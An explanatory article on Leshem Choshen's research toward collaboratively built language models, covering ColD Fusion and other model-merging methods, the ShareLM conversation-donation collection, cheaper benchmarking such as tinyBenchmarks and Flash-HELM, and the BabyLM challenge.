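# Leshem Choshen's case for open science and collaboratively built language models

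## 2021 to 2023: the proposal to build models like open-source software

Leshem Choshen is a computer scientist who studies language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, and argues that many independent groups should build them together, much as programmers build open-source software. Choshen studied at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, completing a doctorate in 2022 in natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. According to Choshen's *Curriculum Vitae*, Choshen also worked at IBM Research while studying, from 2016 on Project Debater, a system that debated people in public, and from 2021 as the lead of a project with about five researchers. In 2023 Choshen began a postdoctoral position shared between MIT and IBM. The Weizmann Institute of Science announced in *Open-source language models* (December 2025) that Choshen would join its Department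 of Computer Science and Applied Mathematics in September 2026.

Colin Raffel, a machine-learning researcher then at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, made the comparison with open-source software before Choshen did. He published it as a blog post in December 2021 and as a shorter magazine article in 2023. Choshen was working on a closely related technique at the time, and the two were soon writing papers together.

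### Weights, training and three meanings of "open"

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for computing with them. Given some text, the model computes a probability for each word that might come next. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time until those probabilities fit the training text well.

Most training happens in two stages. The first, pretraining, uses huge amounts of text and is expensive. One estimate put the cost at about $4.6 million for GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. The second stage, fine-tuning, costs far less. It takes a copy of the pretrained model and trains it a bit further on a particular task, such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative. A base model is any model used as the starting point for further training.

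A few groups pretrain models and many fine-tune them. Choshen, Venezian and colleagues (2022) roughly measured this in *Fusing finetuned models for better pretraining*. They picked 20 papers from a 2021 conference and found that 14 had fine-tuned a model and none had pretrained one. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, held about 27,000 of them at the time, mostly fine-tuned. Researchers were paying for a lot of training that served only one purpose, because hardly anyone reused the fine-tuned models. T5-Small, a pretrained Google model, had 3 million downloads in a month, while its most popular fine-tuned version had 30,000.

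People use the word "open" for different properties of a model, which causes confusion. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. To learn much about how it was made, outsiders also need the training data and code, which many developers of open-weight models don't release. Collaborative building concerns who can change the model. A collaboratively built model is improved by many independent contributors, the people or groups who each train a copy of the shared model and send the result back.

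A model can be open without being collaboratively built. Google released BERT in 2018, and people have downloaded its public weights tens of millions of times, but outsiders never had a way to get their improvements into BERT itself. In ColD Fusion, a scheme that Choshen later worked on, contributors share their weights but keep their data private, so collaboration doesn't require open data. It isn't possible with a closed model, whose developer keeps the weights private, because outsiders have no copy to train.

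### Frozen models and the example of Python

In *A Call to Build Models Like We Build Open-Source Software*, Raffel (2021) made two complaints about pretrained models. The first is that people use a released model unchanged until a better one replaces it, even when they know of biases or gaps that more training might fix. The second is that most researchers have no say in the design of models they use every day, because pretraining is so expensive that small teams inside rich companies make most of the popular ones.

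Raffel draws a contrast with the programming language Python. If Python had stayed as it was at its first release, he points out, it would lack Boolean variables, sets, Unicode support and many other features that programmers now take for granted. It would also lack thousands of bug fixes, most of which came from a loose community of outside developers. Those developers could work together because they had good tools: systems that record every change, tests that run automatically, and agreed ways of combining different people's work. Raffel proposes developing the same kind of tools for models.

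Volunteers had built models before. The later article, *Building Machine Learning Models Like Open Source Software* (Raffel, 2023), mentions SahajBERT, a Bengali model that volunteers trained on pooled hardware, and BLOOM, a large multilingual model from the international research project BigScience. Raffel takes them as a sign that people want to build models together but lack mature tools for it. They also show that a crowd can train a model once and then leave it unchanged, which is why the proposal stresses continual updating so heavily.

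Raffel later told Analytics India Magazine that open development by a huge community is "a more effective and equitable mode of development" than work behind closed doors. It is easy to accept that this approach is more equitable if it works at all, but whether it would be more effective was uncertain. Python shows that a large community can keep improving code for decades, but model weights differ from code in important ways, and most of the 2021 post is an attempt to identify those differences.

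### Five things the analogy needs

Raffel illustrates the plan with a hypothetical model, the Community Language Model Project (CLAMP). A university with little computing power trains it until it is reasonably good, releases it as version 1.0.0 with a set of tests, and invites anyone to improve it. For this to happen in practice, five things have to work.

A programmer who fixes a bug sends a patch that records only the lines that changed, and the project keeps the full history of patches. This is harder with models because gradient descent, the standard training method, changes every weight at every step. Sharing even a minor improvement means sending the whole model, and storing every intermediate version is impractical. Raffel proposes training fewer weights, and had already developed a method for doing so with Yi-Lin Sung and Varun Nair. The method estimates how strongly each weight affects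 the model's output (its Fisher information), then trains only the most influential weights. Updating as few as 0.5% of the weights gave results similar to updating all of them. For a model with a billion weights, that means sending five million numbers and their positions.

A contributor can also leave the original weights alone and train a small add-on network, known as an adapter. In models made of many sub-networks, only a few of which run on any given input, a contributor can replace one sub-network and leave the rest unchanged. If a model looks things up in an external collection of text, updating it can be as simple as editing the collection. Raffel calls all this "preliminary evidence", which seems fair because each technique worked in its own experiment, but nobody had run a long-lived project on any of them.

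**Merging.** When two programmers change the same line in incompatible ways, version-control software often cannot resolve the conflict, so a person has to. Models have a similar conflict when two contributors train separate copies of the same base model and end up with different weights. The simplest solution is to average each weight across the two copies. If a weight is 0.2 in one copy and 0.6 in the other, the merged model gets 0.4. Michael Matena and Raffel had refined this by giving more influence to the more important value, again using Fisher information. If that weight matters three times as much to the first copy as to the second, the merged value is 0.3.

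Raffel admits that plain averaging can make a model worse when the contributors trained on different kinds of data, and that researchers still had to work out when merging is safe. Averaging also differs from version control, which stops and reports a conflict. Two models can always be averaged, so a bad merge produces no error message, and somebody has to notice that the merged model is worse.

In an open-source project, a contributor submits a change, automated tests check that the software still works, and a small group of maintainers decides whether to accept it. For a pretrained model, the obvious test is to fine-tune it on a range of tasks and see how well it does. This takes a lot of computation, because each fine-tuning run takes hundreds or thousands of training steps, a serious evaluation covers dozens of tasks, and the project would have to repeat the evaluation for every proposed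 change. Raffel suggests reusing the results of earlier fine-tuning runs, or building models that handle many tasks without fine-tuning and can be tested simply by running them. In 2021 such models often did worse than specialised ones, but they have since become the normal kind of language model, so testing is now less of a problem.

Raffel's 2023 article, *Building Machine Learning Models Like Open Source Software*, raises a harder problem than cost. A sorting function is correct if it returns the list in order, but a model has no such specification. Following the software-engineering researcher Christian Kästner, Raffel grants that one can ask whether a model is acceptable but not whether it is correct. If an update improves a model on thirty tasks and harms it on five, no test can settle whether to accept it, because the answer depends on what the model is for and who relies on those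 five tasks. Raffel suggests that projects spell out a model's intended uses and limits so that contributors know what is welcome.

This would help, but the maintainers would still have to make a judgment, and they would have more power than maintainers of ordinary software. Reviewers can tell what a patch to a program does by reading it, but nobody can read five million altered weights, so the maintainers have to rely almost entirely on tests. Whoever chooses the tests largely decides what counts as an improvement. In the CLAMP story, for example, an outside group finds that language models struggle with non-native speakers' English and writes a test for it, which the maintainers adopt. Another group later offers a way to shrink the model, but the maintainers reject it because the smaller version does badly on the new test. Without that test, they might well have accepted it.

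Open-source software allows for such disagreements through forking, which means that anyone unhappy with a project's decisions can copy the code and develop it separately, as Ubuntu's makers did with the Debian operating system. CLAMP is also forked when its maintainers decide that handling computer code is outside the project's scope.

**Version numbers and backward compatibility.** Many software projects use three-part version numbers to tell users how disruptive an update will be. Raffel carries the scheme over to models almost unchanged:

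| Release | In software | In a model | In the CLAMP story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (1.0.1) | Fixes bugs, adds no features | Changes only weights, with no significant loss on supported tasks | Extra training by two groups, merged |
| Minor (1.1.0) | Adds features; existing code still runs | May change the architecture but keeps most of the weights | A way to add further languages |
| Major (2.0.0) | May break existing code | Replaces the whole model, for the same uses | A new architecture, trained from scratch |

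For software, backward compatibility means that whatever worked before still works. For a model, Raffel takes it to mean that an update causes "no significant loss" of performance on the tasks the model targets, and that the model still accepts the same kinds of input and gives the same kinds of output. An image model that loses the ability to use depth information in an update has broken compatibility. A patch number indicates that an update is compatible, but only tests can confirm this, so versioning has all the problems of testing, including the question of how much loss is acceptable.

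Another weak point is that CLAMP, in the last row of the table, reaches version 2.0.0 only because a foundation donates the money to train a new model. Rewriting a program from scratch takes a lot of people's time, but retraining a model also takes a lot of hardware, which volunteers cannot supply by donating their time. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) argue in *If open source is to win, it must go public* that models need computing power, further training, deployment and oversight in a way that software does not, and that only a few actors can currently provide these. They propose public infrastructure and institutions alongside open source. Contributors can improve a base model a lot through merging and small patches, but somebody has to pay to train the first one and, eventually, its replacement.

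**Reusable modules.** Programmers install packages that other people maintain, and a package manager fetches compatible versions of whatever those packages need. Raffel imagines a core model for understanding language to which users could attach one module for reading a new language, another for looking things up in Wikipedia and another for generating text. Each module would specify which versions of the core it works with. Raffel concedes that this kind of reuse was rare. This requirement also depends most on the others, since a module built for version 1.1 of the core is useless if version 1.2 changes the core's weights.

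### Where Choshen's work joins in

Choshen came to this idea through work on merging models. In April 2022, four months after Raffel's post, Choshen and colleagues, all at IBM, published a paper proposing to average existing fine-tuned models to get a better base model, which they called fusing. They cite Matena and Raffel's merging method as parallel work and do not use the software analogy. Choshen's CV lists an internal IBM distinction for ColD Fusion in 2021, so the two lines of thought probably began separately.

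By the end of 2022, Choshen and Raffel were co-authors. Their paper with Don-Yehiya, Venezian and colleagues, *ColD Fusion* (2022), turns merging into a repeating cycle in which contributors fine-tune a shared base model and a central server averages the results. *ColD Fusion* cites Raffel's 2021 work when it introduces recycling, which means using other people's fine-tuned models to make a better base model. It also borrows a term from software, calling the server a "Repository".

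Of the proposal's requirements, this work most directly addresses merging. It only partly meets the requirement for updates that need little data transfer, because contributors send back the full set of weights, though only once, after training. Two later papers with Raffel, both in ML Anthology's list of Choshen's publications, address more of the plan. ComPEFT compresses updates by dropping some of the changes and storing the rest less precisely, and a survey of "MoErging" covers ways of reusing specialised modules. Testing also became a large part of Choshen's research. In the 2025 talk *Communal AI*, Choshen presented merging and cheaper evaluation as ways around the prohibitive cost of developing language models. Raffel, rather than Choshen, pursued version control. Raffel and Kandpal presented a tool for it, git-theta, in *Building Machine Learning Models like Open-Source Software with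 git-theta* in 2023.

Of the five requirements, merging has advanced the most. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes its move from a niche technique to a mainstream part of language-model development. The tools around it have lagged. In August 2026, *MergeSE*, which presents a program for combining and testing models that work on computer code, still described an "infrastructure gap" in software-engineering research, where each new fine-tuned model risks becoming "another isolated artifact".

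Don-Yehiya and colleagues had anticipated this. They wrote that deployment was perhaps the most important limitation of ColD Fusion, because they had a method but no platform. Somebody would still have to host the models and make sure that no contributor sent in a faulty or malicious one.

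## 2022 to 2024: recycling and merging fine-tuned models

ColD Fusion, short for Collaborative Descent Fusion, gives a specific procedure for the merging part of Raffel's proposal. It starts with a pretrained model in a shared repository. Each contributor downloads the model, fine-tunes it on a private dataset and uploads the resulting weights. The repository averages the uploaded weights to make a new base model, which replaces the old one. The contributors then download the new model and repeat the process.

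The averaging step treats every contributor equally:

new weights = (sum of the contributors' weights) ÷ (number of contributors)

The repository averages each weight in the model separately. Suppose that one weight is 0.50 in the base model and that three contributors return it as 0.56, 0.47 and 0.62. The new value is their average, 0.55. Everyone starts the next round from 0.55, including the contributor whose data had pulled the weight down to 0.47.

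The repository does no training. Contributors fine-tune for their own purposes, as many would have done anyway, and the shared model improves as a by-product. The usual way to get a similar benefit is multitask training, in which one group collects many datasets and trains a model on all of them together, but independent contributors often can't or won't share their data.

### The main experiment

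Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested the scheme on RoBERTa-base, a language model from 2019 with about 120 million weights. They used 35 English datasets, mostly for sorting text by sentiment or topic, or for judging whether one sentence follows from another. In each of 30 rounds, they picked eight datasets at random and fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each, simulating eight contributors. They ran the experiment five times with different random seeds.

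ColD Fusion scored each base model by fine-tuning it on each of the 35 datasets separately and averaging the test results. It scored the original RoBERTa the same way, so the comparison isolates the value of a better starting point. The ColD Fusion model gained up to 2.33 points over RoBERTa, against 1.62 for ordinary multitask training and 0.92 for a single merge of the kind Choshen had proposed earlier that year. Repeating the cycle added more than the first merge did.

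ColD Fusion improved results on 75% of the datasets and lost no more than 1.73 points on any of the others. MUPPET, an earlier multitask version of RoBERTa trained on more datasets, worsened results on as many datasets as it improved, and lost 40 points on some. Large losses matter for a shared model because people who rely on one task won't upgrade to a version that does much worse on it.

All of these datasets had also been available for training, so the team ran a second test that gave the contributors 24 datasets and held back 12. The improvement on the unseen datasets was about as large as on the others. It was much larger when labels were scarce, and with only 100 labelled examples from each unseen dataset, the ColD Fusion model beat RoBERTa by 6.73 points after 20 rounds. However, the collection had several datasets of each kind, so an unseen sentiment dataset was probably similar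 to some of the 24.

The team also split 50,000 examples from one large dataset among different numbers of contributors. The number of contributors hardly changed the final accuracy, but each doubling added about two rounds. ColD Fusion can therefore use more computation in total than multitask training on the same data, although that computation is divided among many people.

### Why averaging can work

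It is a little surprising that averaging works, because a network's output depends on its weights in a complicated way and the midpoint between two good models could easily be a bad model. This often happens when the two models were trained separately from scratch. A network's internal units can be reordered without changing what it computes, so units in the same position may do different jobs in the two models. Fine-tuned copies of one base model mostly avoid this problem because they share the first part of their training.

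In *Knowledge is a Region in Weight Space for Finetuned Language Models* (2023), Gueta, Venezian, Raffel, Choshen and colleagues treated each fine-tuned copy of RoBERTa as a point in a space with one dimension per weight. They found that models trained on similar data land near each other. When they compared the directions in which fine-tuning had moved the copies, a clustering algorithm using only those directions grouped the models by training dataset with 98% accuracy and by type of task with 90% accuracy.

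Gueta and colleagues took random weighted averages of models fine-tuned on the same dataset and measured their loss (roughly, how wrong their predictions are). The averages had lower loss than the fine-tuned models themselves in 88% of comparisons. For models fine-tuned on different datasets and tested across all of them, the figure was 90%. Fine-tuning apparently stops near the edge of a region of good models, and averaging lands closer to the middle. Moving outwards, past one model and away from another, quickly gave bad results.

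They then used the middle of the region as a base model. For each of 12 datasets, they averaged models trained on the other datasets and fine-tuned the averaged model on the one left out. This beat starting from RoBERTa on nine datasets, matched it on two and did worse on one. The mean gain was 3.06 points according to the abstract and 4.04 according to the body of the paper.

This only partly explains why averaging works. The experiments covered English classification tasks and mainly one small model. The clusters also appeared only when the copies came from the same base model, so a project that moves to a newly pretrained model, as CLAMP does at version 2.0.0, can no longer simply average the old contributions into the new one.

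### Conflicting updates, smaller updates and routing

In the example above, one contributor moved the weight down while the other two moved it up, so these changes partly cancelled in the plain average. In *TIES-Merging* (2023), Yadav, Tam and colleagues, again including Choshen and Raffel, found such disagreements even between two models, and more as the number of models grew. They also found that most fine-tuning changes are unnecessary. A model that keeps the largest 20% of its changes and resets the rest to the base values does about as well as before. When models are averaged, however, the unnecessary changes dilute the important ones.

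TIES-Merging works on the changes, or updates, rather than on the weights themselves:

1. For each model, keep only the largest changes and reset the others to zero.
2. For each weight, add up the positive changes and the negative changes, and choose the direction with the larger total.
3. Average only the changes in that direction, multiply the result by a scaling factor and add it to the base weight.

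The three updates in the example are +0.06, −0.03 and +0.12. If all three are kept in the first step and the scaling factor is 1, the positive changes total 0.18 and the negative change only 0.03, so the method discards the −0.03. The mean of the other two is 0.09, which makes the new weight 0.59 instead of 0.55. The chosen direction depends on the size of the changes as well as on how many contributors agree. If the middle contributor had sent −0.20, that change would have outweighed the other two combined, and the weight would have dropped to 0.30.

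When the team merged several specialised versions of T5-large, a Google model, and used the result without more training, plain averaging scored 59.6 and TIES-Merging scored 76.9. The separate specialists averaged 88.8, so TIES-Merging recovered more than half of what averaging had lost but was still well behind. TIES-Merging also depended on its settings. On the smaller T5-base, without a validation set to tune them, it scored 69.7, compared with 73.2 for Task Arithmetic, an older method that adds all the updates together and scales the total.

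Dropping small changes also makes updates easier to send. *ComPEFT* (Yadav, Choshen and colleagues, 2023) keeps only the direction of the largest changes and gives them all one shared size. If 5% of the changes are kept, an update needs about 0.34 bits per weight instead of 16. In experiments the compressed files were 8 to 50 times smaller, usually with no loss of accuracy. For LLaMA-65B, a model with 65 billion weights, add-on networks compressed 26-fold scored 4.16 points higher than the uncompressed ones on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. This largely meets Raffel's requirement for small updates.

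Another way to deal with conflicts is to keep the specialists separate and use a router, a component that picks one or more of them for each question. *A Survey on Model MoErging* (Yadav, Raffel and colleagues, 2024), which Choshen co-wrote, reviewed a few dozen such methods. Contributors can add or replace one specialist without disturbing the rest, but somebody has to store them all and build the router. Many methods need the specialists' training data to build it, and people who publish fine-tuned models seldom publish the data. The survey points out that when the data is available, multitask training is also possible, and that papers should compare their methods with it but often don't.

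### What the early experiments left open

One team simulated all the contributors in the ColD Fusion experiments. These contributors started each round together, used the same training settings and never submitted a broken model. Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest that a larger project would need to accept uploads at any time rather than in fixed rounds.

To catch malicious or faulty uploads, they suggest testing the shared model regularly and checking how far each upload has moved from the base. The second check matters because averaging gives every contributor some control over the result. With eight contributors, one of them can shift a merged weight by 0.1 by shifting their own copy by an extra 0.8. Checking distances would catch this, or a file of random numbers, but not a harmful change of ordinary size.

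RoBERTa and T5 are also outdated now. Current language models are hundreds of times larger and handle most of those classification tasks without fine-tuning. The early results were a good reason to try the idea on bigger models, and other groups soon did.

### Merging larger models

Yadav, Vu and colleagues (2024), in *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?*, ran 384 merging experiments on Google's PaLM-2, with models of 1 billion to 64 billion weights and up to eight specialists at a time. Larger models were consistently easier to merge, and merging also worked better when the base model had learned to follow instructions before the specialists were trained. When all eight large specialists from a strong base were merged, the merged model often did better on new kinds of task than a model trained on all their data together. The choice of merging method mattered little at the largest sizes,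 which suggests that parts of TIES-Merging compensate for problems specific to small models.

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, went further, with 10,866 merged models of 0.5 billion to 72 billion weights. They trained specialists in nine areas of mathematics, science and programming, and found that the average loss fits a simple formula:

loss = floor + A ÷ (k + b)

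Here k is the number of merged specialists, and the floor is the loss that the merged model approaches as k grows. The value of A sets how much adding specialists can reduce the loss, and b is a small correction. Larger base models have a lower floor and usually a smaller A. The 1/k shape arises because averaging cancels out random differences between updates, and the variance of an average is inversely proportional to the number of updates in it.

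The formula implies that most of the benefit comes early. If b is zero, merging five specialists removes 80% of the gap between a single specialist and the floor, and merging nine removes 89%. Wang and colleagues put the bend in the curve at about five or six. This is rather discouraging for a project that hopes for hundreds of contributors, because the fiftieth upload in a round would add almost nothing. But the formula describes a single merge over a fixed set of subjects. Contributors who bring new subjects, or who start from an improved base as in ColD Fusion, could lower the floor.

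### Merging inside companies

Developers have adopted merging for their own models. Yadav, Vu and colleagues noted in 2024 that Meta had used it for Llama 3 and Google for Gemma 2. *Command A* (2025) describes how the Canadian company Cohere merged specialist models it had trained in-house so that one model would have all their abilities. Anyone can download Command A's weights for non-commercial use, but outsiders contributed none of the specialist models, so it is open-weight but not collaboratively built.

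*Occamy-1.0* (2026) gives a more detailed account of merging two specialist models from the same developer. A plain average of the two beat both on two benchmarks, scored between them on a third and did slightly worse than the better one on a fourth. The report therefore describes merging as "a capability-balancing step rather than a uniform improvement", which seems sensible.

Developers also commonly merge copies of a single model. They save these copies, called checkpoints, during pretraining and average the last few to smooth out random variation. The base model in the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) is an average of the last six checkpoints, weighted toward the later ones, and it did consistently better than any of the six alone. But *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) found only small improvements from similar averages and kept an unmerged checkpoint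 as its main base model.

Merging thus also works on large models, which had been in doubt. But these developers control every model that goes into the merge, so they can match the training settings, pick the best combination and throw away a bad one. An open project can't count on having that control.

### Merging models from strangers

*A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2025) tested merging on models that the public had uploaded to Hugging Face. It used four base models with 3 billion to 8 billion weights, and 12 fine-tuned versions of each. Only a quarter of those versions beat their base model in average score across 16 benchmarks. Merging all 12 with Task Arithmetic beat the base model in every case, by about 1 point on average. TIES-Merging gained only 0.13 points, and two newer methods made the models worse.

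This result is somewhat encouraging for Choshen's case, because a dozen mostly disappointing models from people who never coordinated merged into a model slightly better than the original. But a gain of 1 point is small, and for one of the four base models the merge never matched the best single fine-tuned version.

A study from Raffel's own group is harder on the idea of recycling. Liu, Je and colleagues (2026), in *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging*, collected 958 public LoRAs for Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct, a model from Meta. A LoRA is a popular kind of adapter that stores the change to a large grid of weights as the product of two much smaller grids. The team imagined a user with a new task and 100 labelled examples. The user could spend those examples on choosing and weighting other people's LoRAs, or simply train a new one. The study compared these options on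 62 tasks:

| What the user does | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Uses the original model with no training | 46.7% |
| Averages 30 random public LoRAs | 49.6% |
| Selects 30 public LoRAs and tunes how much each counts | 65.2% |
| Trains a new LoRA on the 100 examples | 65.7% |
| Merges the new LoRA with selected public ones | 67.5% |
| Merges the new LoRA with 30 LoRAs made of random numbers | 67.2% |

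In the last two rows, adding public LoRAs to the user's own helped a little, but adding random numbers helped almost as much. So most of the benefit can't have come from anything the public LoRAs had learned. Liu and colleagues think the extra components mainly keep the user's model from fitting its 100 examples too closely.

They did get real transfer when they replaced the public LoRAs with ones they had trained on the other test tasks. The advantage shrank as they removed the most relevant LoRAs, until the remaining ones did no better than random numbers. They conclude that earlier successes may have depended on closely related tasks, which are easy to arrange in a laboratory but rare in public collections. This plausibly applies to ColD Fusion's 6.73-point gain too, because its datasets had so much in common.

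Both studies tested whether models that people made for unrelated reasons are useful to others, and so far such models have barely helped. Neither study tested the full ColD Fusion cycle, in which contributors keep returning to a shared base model as it improves. An organised project could ask for contributions on related tasks and set common training rules. To find out why the public LoRAs helped so little, Liu and colleagues would have needed to know how people had trained them, but most uploads came with little documentation.

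## 2023 to 2026: sharing conversations, evaluation and small-scale training

A project that merges models trained by strangers needs training data and tests of whether a merge helped. From 2023, Choshen worked on shared datasets and tests, and on BabyLM, a competition that makes pretraining affordable by limiting the amount of training text.

### Collecting conversations with chatbots

Companies can see the conversations people have with their chatbots. A user who corrects an answer or clicks thumbs-down gives human feedback, meaning any rating, correction or reaction that developers can use to improve a model. In *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) argue that companies use these conversations internally to train their own models, leaving open research far behind. Releasing a model's weights doesn't solve this, because people can then run the model on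 their own computers, where its developer never sees the conversations. Choshen also led *The Future of Open Human Feedback*, a 2025 paper with 20 authors, according to Choshen's CV.

ShareLM includes a Chrome extension that lets people donate their chats. It works with ChatGPT and two common interfaces for open models. A new user accepts the terms and gets a random ID instead of creating an account. The extension then saves each conversation on the user's computer, and a banner shows that it is recording and offers a button to stop. The user has 24 hours to rate the conversation or delete it. After that the extension sends it to the project's server, where a script removes names, addresses and phone numbers. The team checks the data by hand before publishing it.

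Recording is automatic because the team wanted sharing to take no effort. An earlier extension, ShareGPT, made users click a button for each conversation they shared. It gathered over 400,000 ChatGPT conversations, 90,000 of which became a public dataset, but is no longer active.

The ShareLM collection held over 2.3 million conversations with more than 40 models when the paper came out. Most came from existing datasets that the team had converted to one format. More than a million came from WildChat, a set of conversations with ChatGPT. Don-Yehiya and colleagues say the extension's number of users was "still not large", and they don't report how many conversations it had contributed. In November 2025 Choshen put the total at over 4.5 million in a Bluesky post prompted by another researcher's release of 2 million new chats, which would explain most of the growth.

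ShareLM has done well at making scattered datasets usable together, but there is little evidence yet that volunteers will supply a steady stream of new conversations. The 10 participants in a study rated the installation 4.8 out of 5, but averaged only 2.7 when asked how often they used open models, from 1 (never) to 5 (all the time). Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest that model hosts could collect the conversations instead, which would scale better because users wouldn't have to install anything. The paper doesn't test whether training on the collection improves a model.

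Privacy is a more serious problem. People tell chatbots about their health, their jobs and other people, and a script that deletes names can miss a description that identifies someone. The team warns that nobody should assume shared text is fully anonymous. The random ID adds some risk because it links all of one person's chats, and a reader may be able to identify someone from twenty conversations even if one wouldn't be enough. The 24-hour delay helps only if people use it, and half of the participants in the small study said they had used the extension's window to rate or delete anything.

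ShareLM users can ask the team to remove a chat after publication, but other people have probably downloaded it by then. The team can't undo the release the way an open-source project can undo a bad patch in its next version. ColD Fusion avoids this problem because contributors keep their data. ShareLM gives researchers conversations they can inspect and reuse for many purposes, but its contributors have less privacy.

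### Cheaper tests

Raffel's proposal depended on testing every contribution, which most groups couldn't afford. Testing one model on HELM, a broad benchmark (a standard set of test questions) from Stanford, took over $10,000 or 4,000 hours of processor time. In *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)* (2023), which Choshen supervised, Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues investigated how much of that computation was necessary.

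They took HELM's published scores for 37 models and simulated 1,000 alternative versions of the benchmark, each with a different random selection of tasks or questions. If the models' ranking hardly changes between versions, the selection is reliable. They measured this with Decision Impact on Reliability (DIoR), the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for how well the simulated results agree with the original ones.

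HELM had more questions than it needed and too few tasks. A tenth of the questions gave nearly the same ranking, but a different choice of 16 tasks would quite likely have changed the ranking. Dropping whole tasks, a common way to save money, is therefore a bad idea.

Perlitz and colleagues used these results to design Flash-HELM, which tests a new model on a small sample first and stops if the model clearly belongs near the bottom. A better model goes on to larger samples, and only a candidate for first place needs the full test. On seven models left out of the analysis, Flash-HELM gave ranks close to the full benchmark's with up to 200 times less computation.

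However, models next to each other in the ranking often swapped places even when the team used every question. This matters for a collaboratively built model because its maintainers mostly have to compare the current version with a slightly different one.

HELM's scoring method made the problem worse. It scored each model by its mean win rate, the share of other models it beats, averaged over the tasks. Suppose model A beats model B on two of three tasks, so A scores 67% and B scores 33%. Someone then adds two variants of B that are slightly worse than B on every task. A still scores 67%, because it beats all three other models on two tasks and none on the third. B now beats both variants on every task and scores 78%, so it takes first place without having improved. Perlitz and colleagues found a real case in which a weaker model's presence reversed the order of the top two. A project with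 hundreds of closely related versions would run into this constantly, so it should compare actual scores rather than win rates.

Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, with Choshen as a co-author, reduced the number of questions further by choosing them carefully. They borrowed item response theory from the design of school and university exams. In its simplest form, the theory gives each model an ability and each question a difficulty, along with a number for how strongly the question depends on that ability:

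chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − dependence × ability))

A model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance on one of difficulty 2, if both questions have a dependence of 1. The version in the paper uses several abilities, since a model may be good at law and bad at algebra.

The team estimated these numbers from public results for 395 models, setting aside a quarter of the models for testing. They then grouped similar questions and picked one from each group. A new model answers only the chosen questions, and each answer counts in proportion to the size of its group. The formula also predicts how the model would do on the remaining questions, and the final estimate combines this prediction with the weighted score.

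| Benchmark | Questions in full | Questions in the tiny version |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | about 14,000 | 100 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | about 29,000 | 600 |
| HELM Lite | about 10,000 | 1,000 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 805 | 100 |

The estimates were off by about 2 percentage points on average. On MMLU, the error stayed below 4 points for all but one very weak model. The method was also accurate on 40 models specialised in fields such as biology or finance. This is encouraging because contributors to a shared model would often submit such models.

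An error of 2 points is fine for judging roughly whether a model is good, but many contributions would change the score by less. Merging a dozen public models gained only about 1 point in the study by Hitit and colleagues. Some of the error may cancel when two versions answer the same 100 questions, but maintainers would be wise to use the tiny test to reject bad uploads and run the full test before accepting a small improvement. Maia Polo and colleagues also warn that the chosen questions go out of date as models change, so somebody has to keep updating them.

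These methods work on tests made of separate questions. Many current tests give an AI agent a long task, such as fixing a program, and are much harder to shorten. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a Hugging Face post by Choshen and three co-authors, reports that one leaderboard spent about $40,000 to test 9 models on 9 agent benchmarks. One run of GAIA, an agent benchmark, can cost $2,829 with a leading model. According to daily.dev's summary of the post, researchers can make question-based tests 100 to 200 times cheaper without changing the rankings, but agent tests only 2 to 3.5 times. Cost is therefore a problem again, after the earlier papers had largely solved it. The post recommends sharing results so that fewer people run the same test.

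### A shared record of test results

Shared results are useful only if they are comparable, and often they aren't. Different groups reported MMLU scores of 63.7 and 48.8 for the same model, Meta's LLaMA 65B, because they used different software to run the test.

One source of such differences is how researchers turn a dataset into prompts. Bandel, Perlitz and colleagues (2024) write in *Unitxt* that researchers usually write the code for this for one combination of dataset, task and model, which makes it hard to reuse. Unitxt, an IBM software library that Choshen helped to develop, provides a common way to prepare data and run evaluations, built from modules that researchers can share and reuse.

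The EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers who study how people test AI, collects test results in a public database called EEE_datastore. Hugging Face, the University of Edinburgh and the open research group EleutherAI host the coalition, according to its *Introducing Evaluation Cards*. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) explains how the database works. Each record covers one run of a test and gives the scores, who ran the test, and the model and settings they used. It can also include the model's answer to every question. By May 2026 the database had more than 200,000 results covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. The team estimates that repeating those runs would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

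Anyone can submit results, whether from their own tests, a paper or a public leaderboard. Software checks the format, and a group of core maintainers has the final say in disputes. The maintainers never overwrite an accepted record, and if two groups report different scores for the same model, as with LLaMA 65B, the database keeps both. Significant contributors can become co-authors. Choshen is the last of the paper's roughly fifty authors and has also done some hands-on work. Choshen's Hugging Face profile shows an update to the database in mid-2026.

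The database can record the information needed for comparisons, but it relies on people to supply it. 98% of the records did not include the service that ran the model. Detailed answers are also optional, although methods like tinyBenchmarks depend on them. Researchers are trying to work around such gaps. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) predicts how a model would score on a test it has never taken, using its answers on other tests and other models' answers on that one.

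The database also reflects what people choose to test. Five companies made 23 of the 24 most frequently tested systems. An open project can use this data to design cheap tests and compare its models with others, but a newly merged model has no results yet, so the project still has to run at least some tests.

### BabyLM and small-scale pretraining

Shared data and tests do little to reduce the cost of pretraining. Choshen started BabyLM with pretraining in mind and has helped organise it since its first round in 2023. In that round, teams pretrained language models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category. A child hears roughly 100 million words by early adolescence, while companies train their models on trillions. The organisers provided a standard text collection, including transcribed speech and children's books, and gave all models the same tests of grammar and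 language understanding.

Many teams tried to imitate childhood further by training on simple text before harder text. The organisers reported that this mostly didn't help, and that the best entries used an improved model architecture. Companies are unlikely to publish their failed pretraining ideas, so it is useful to have these results in the open.

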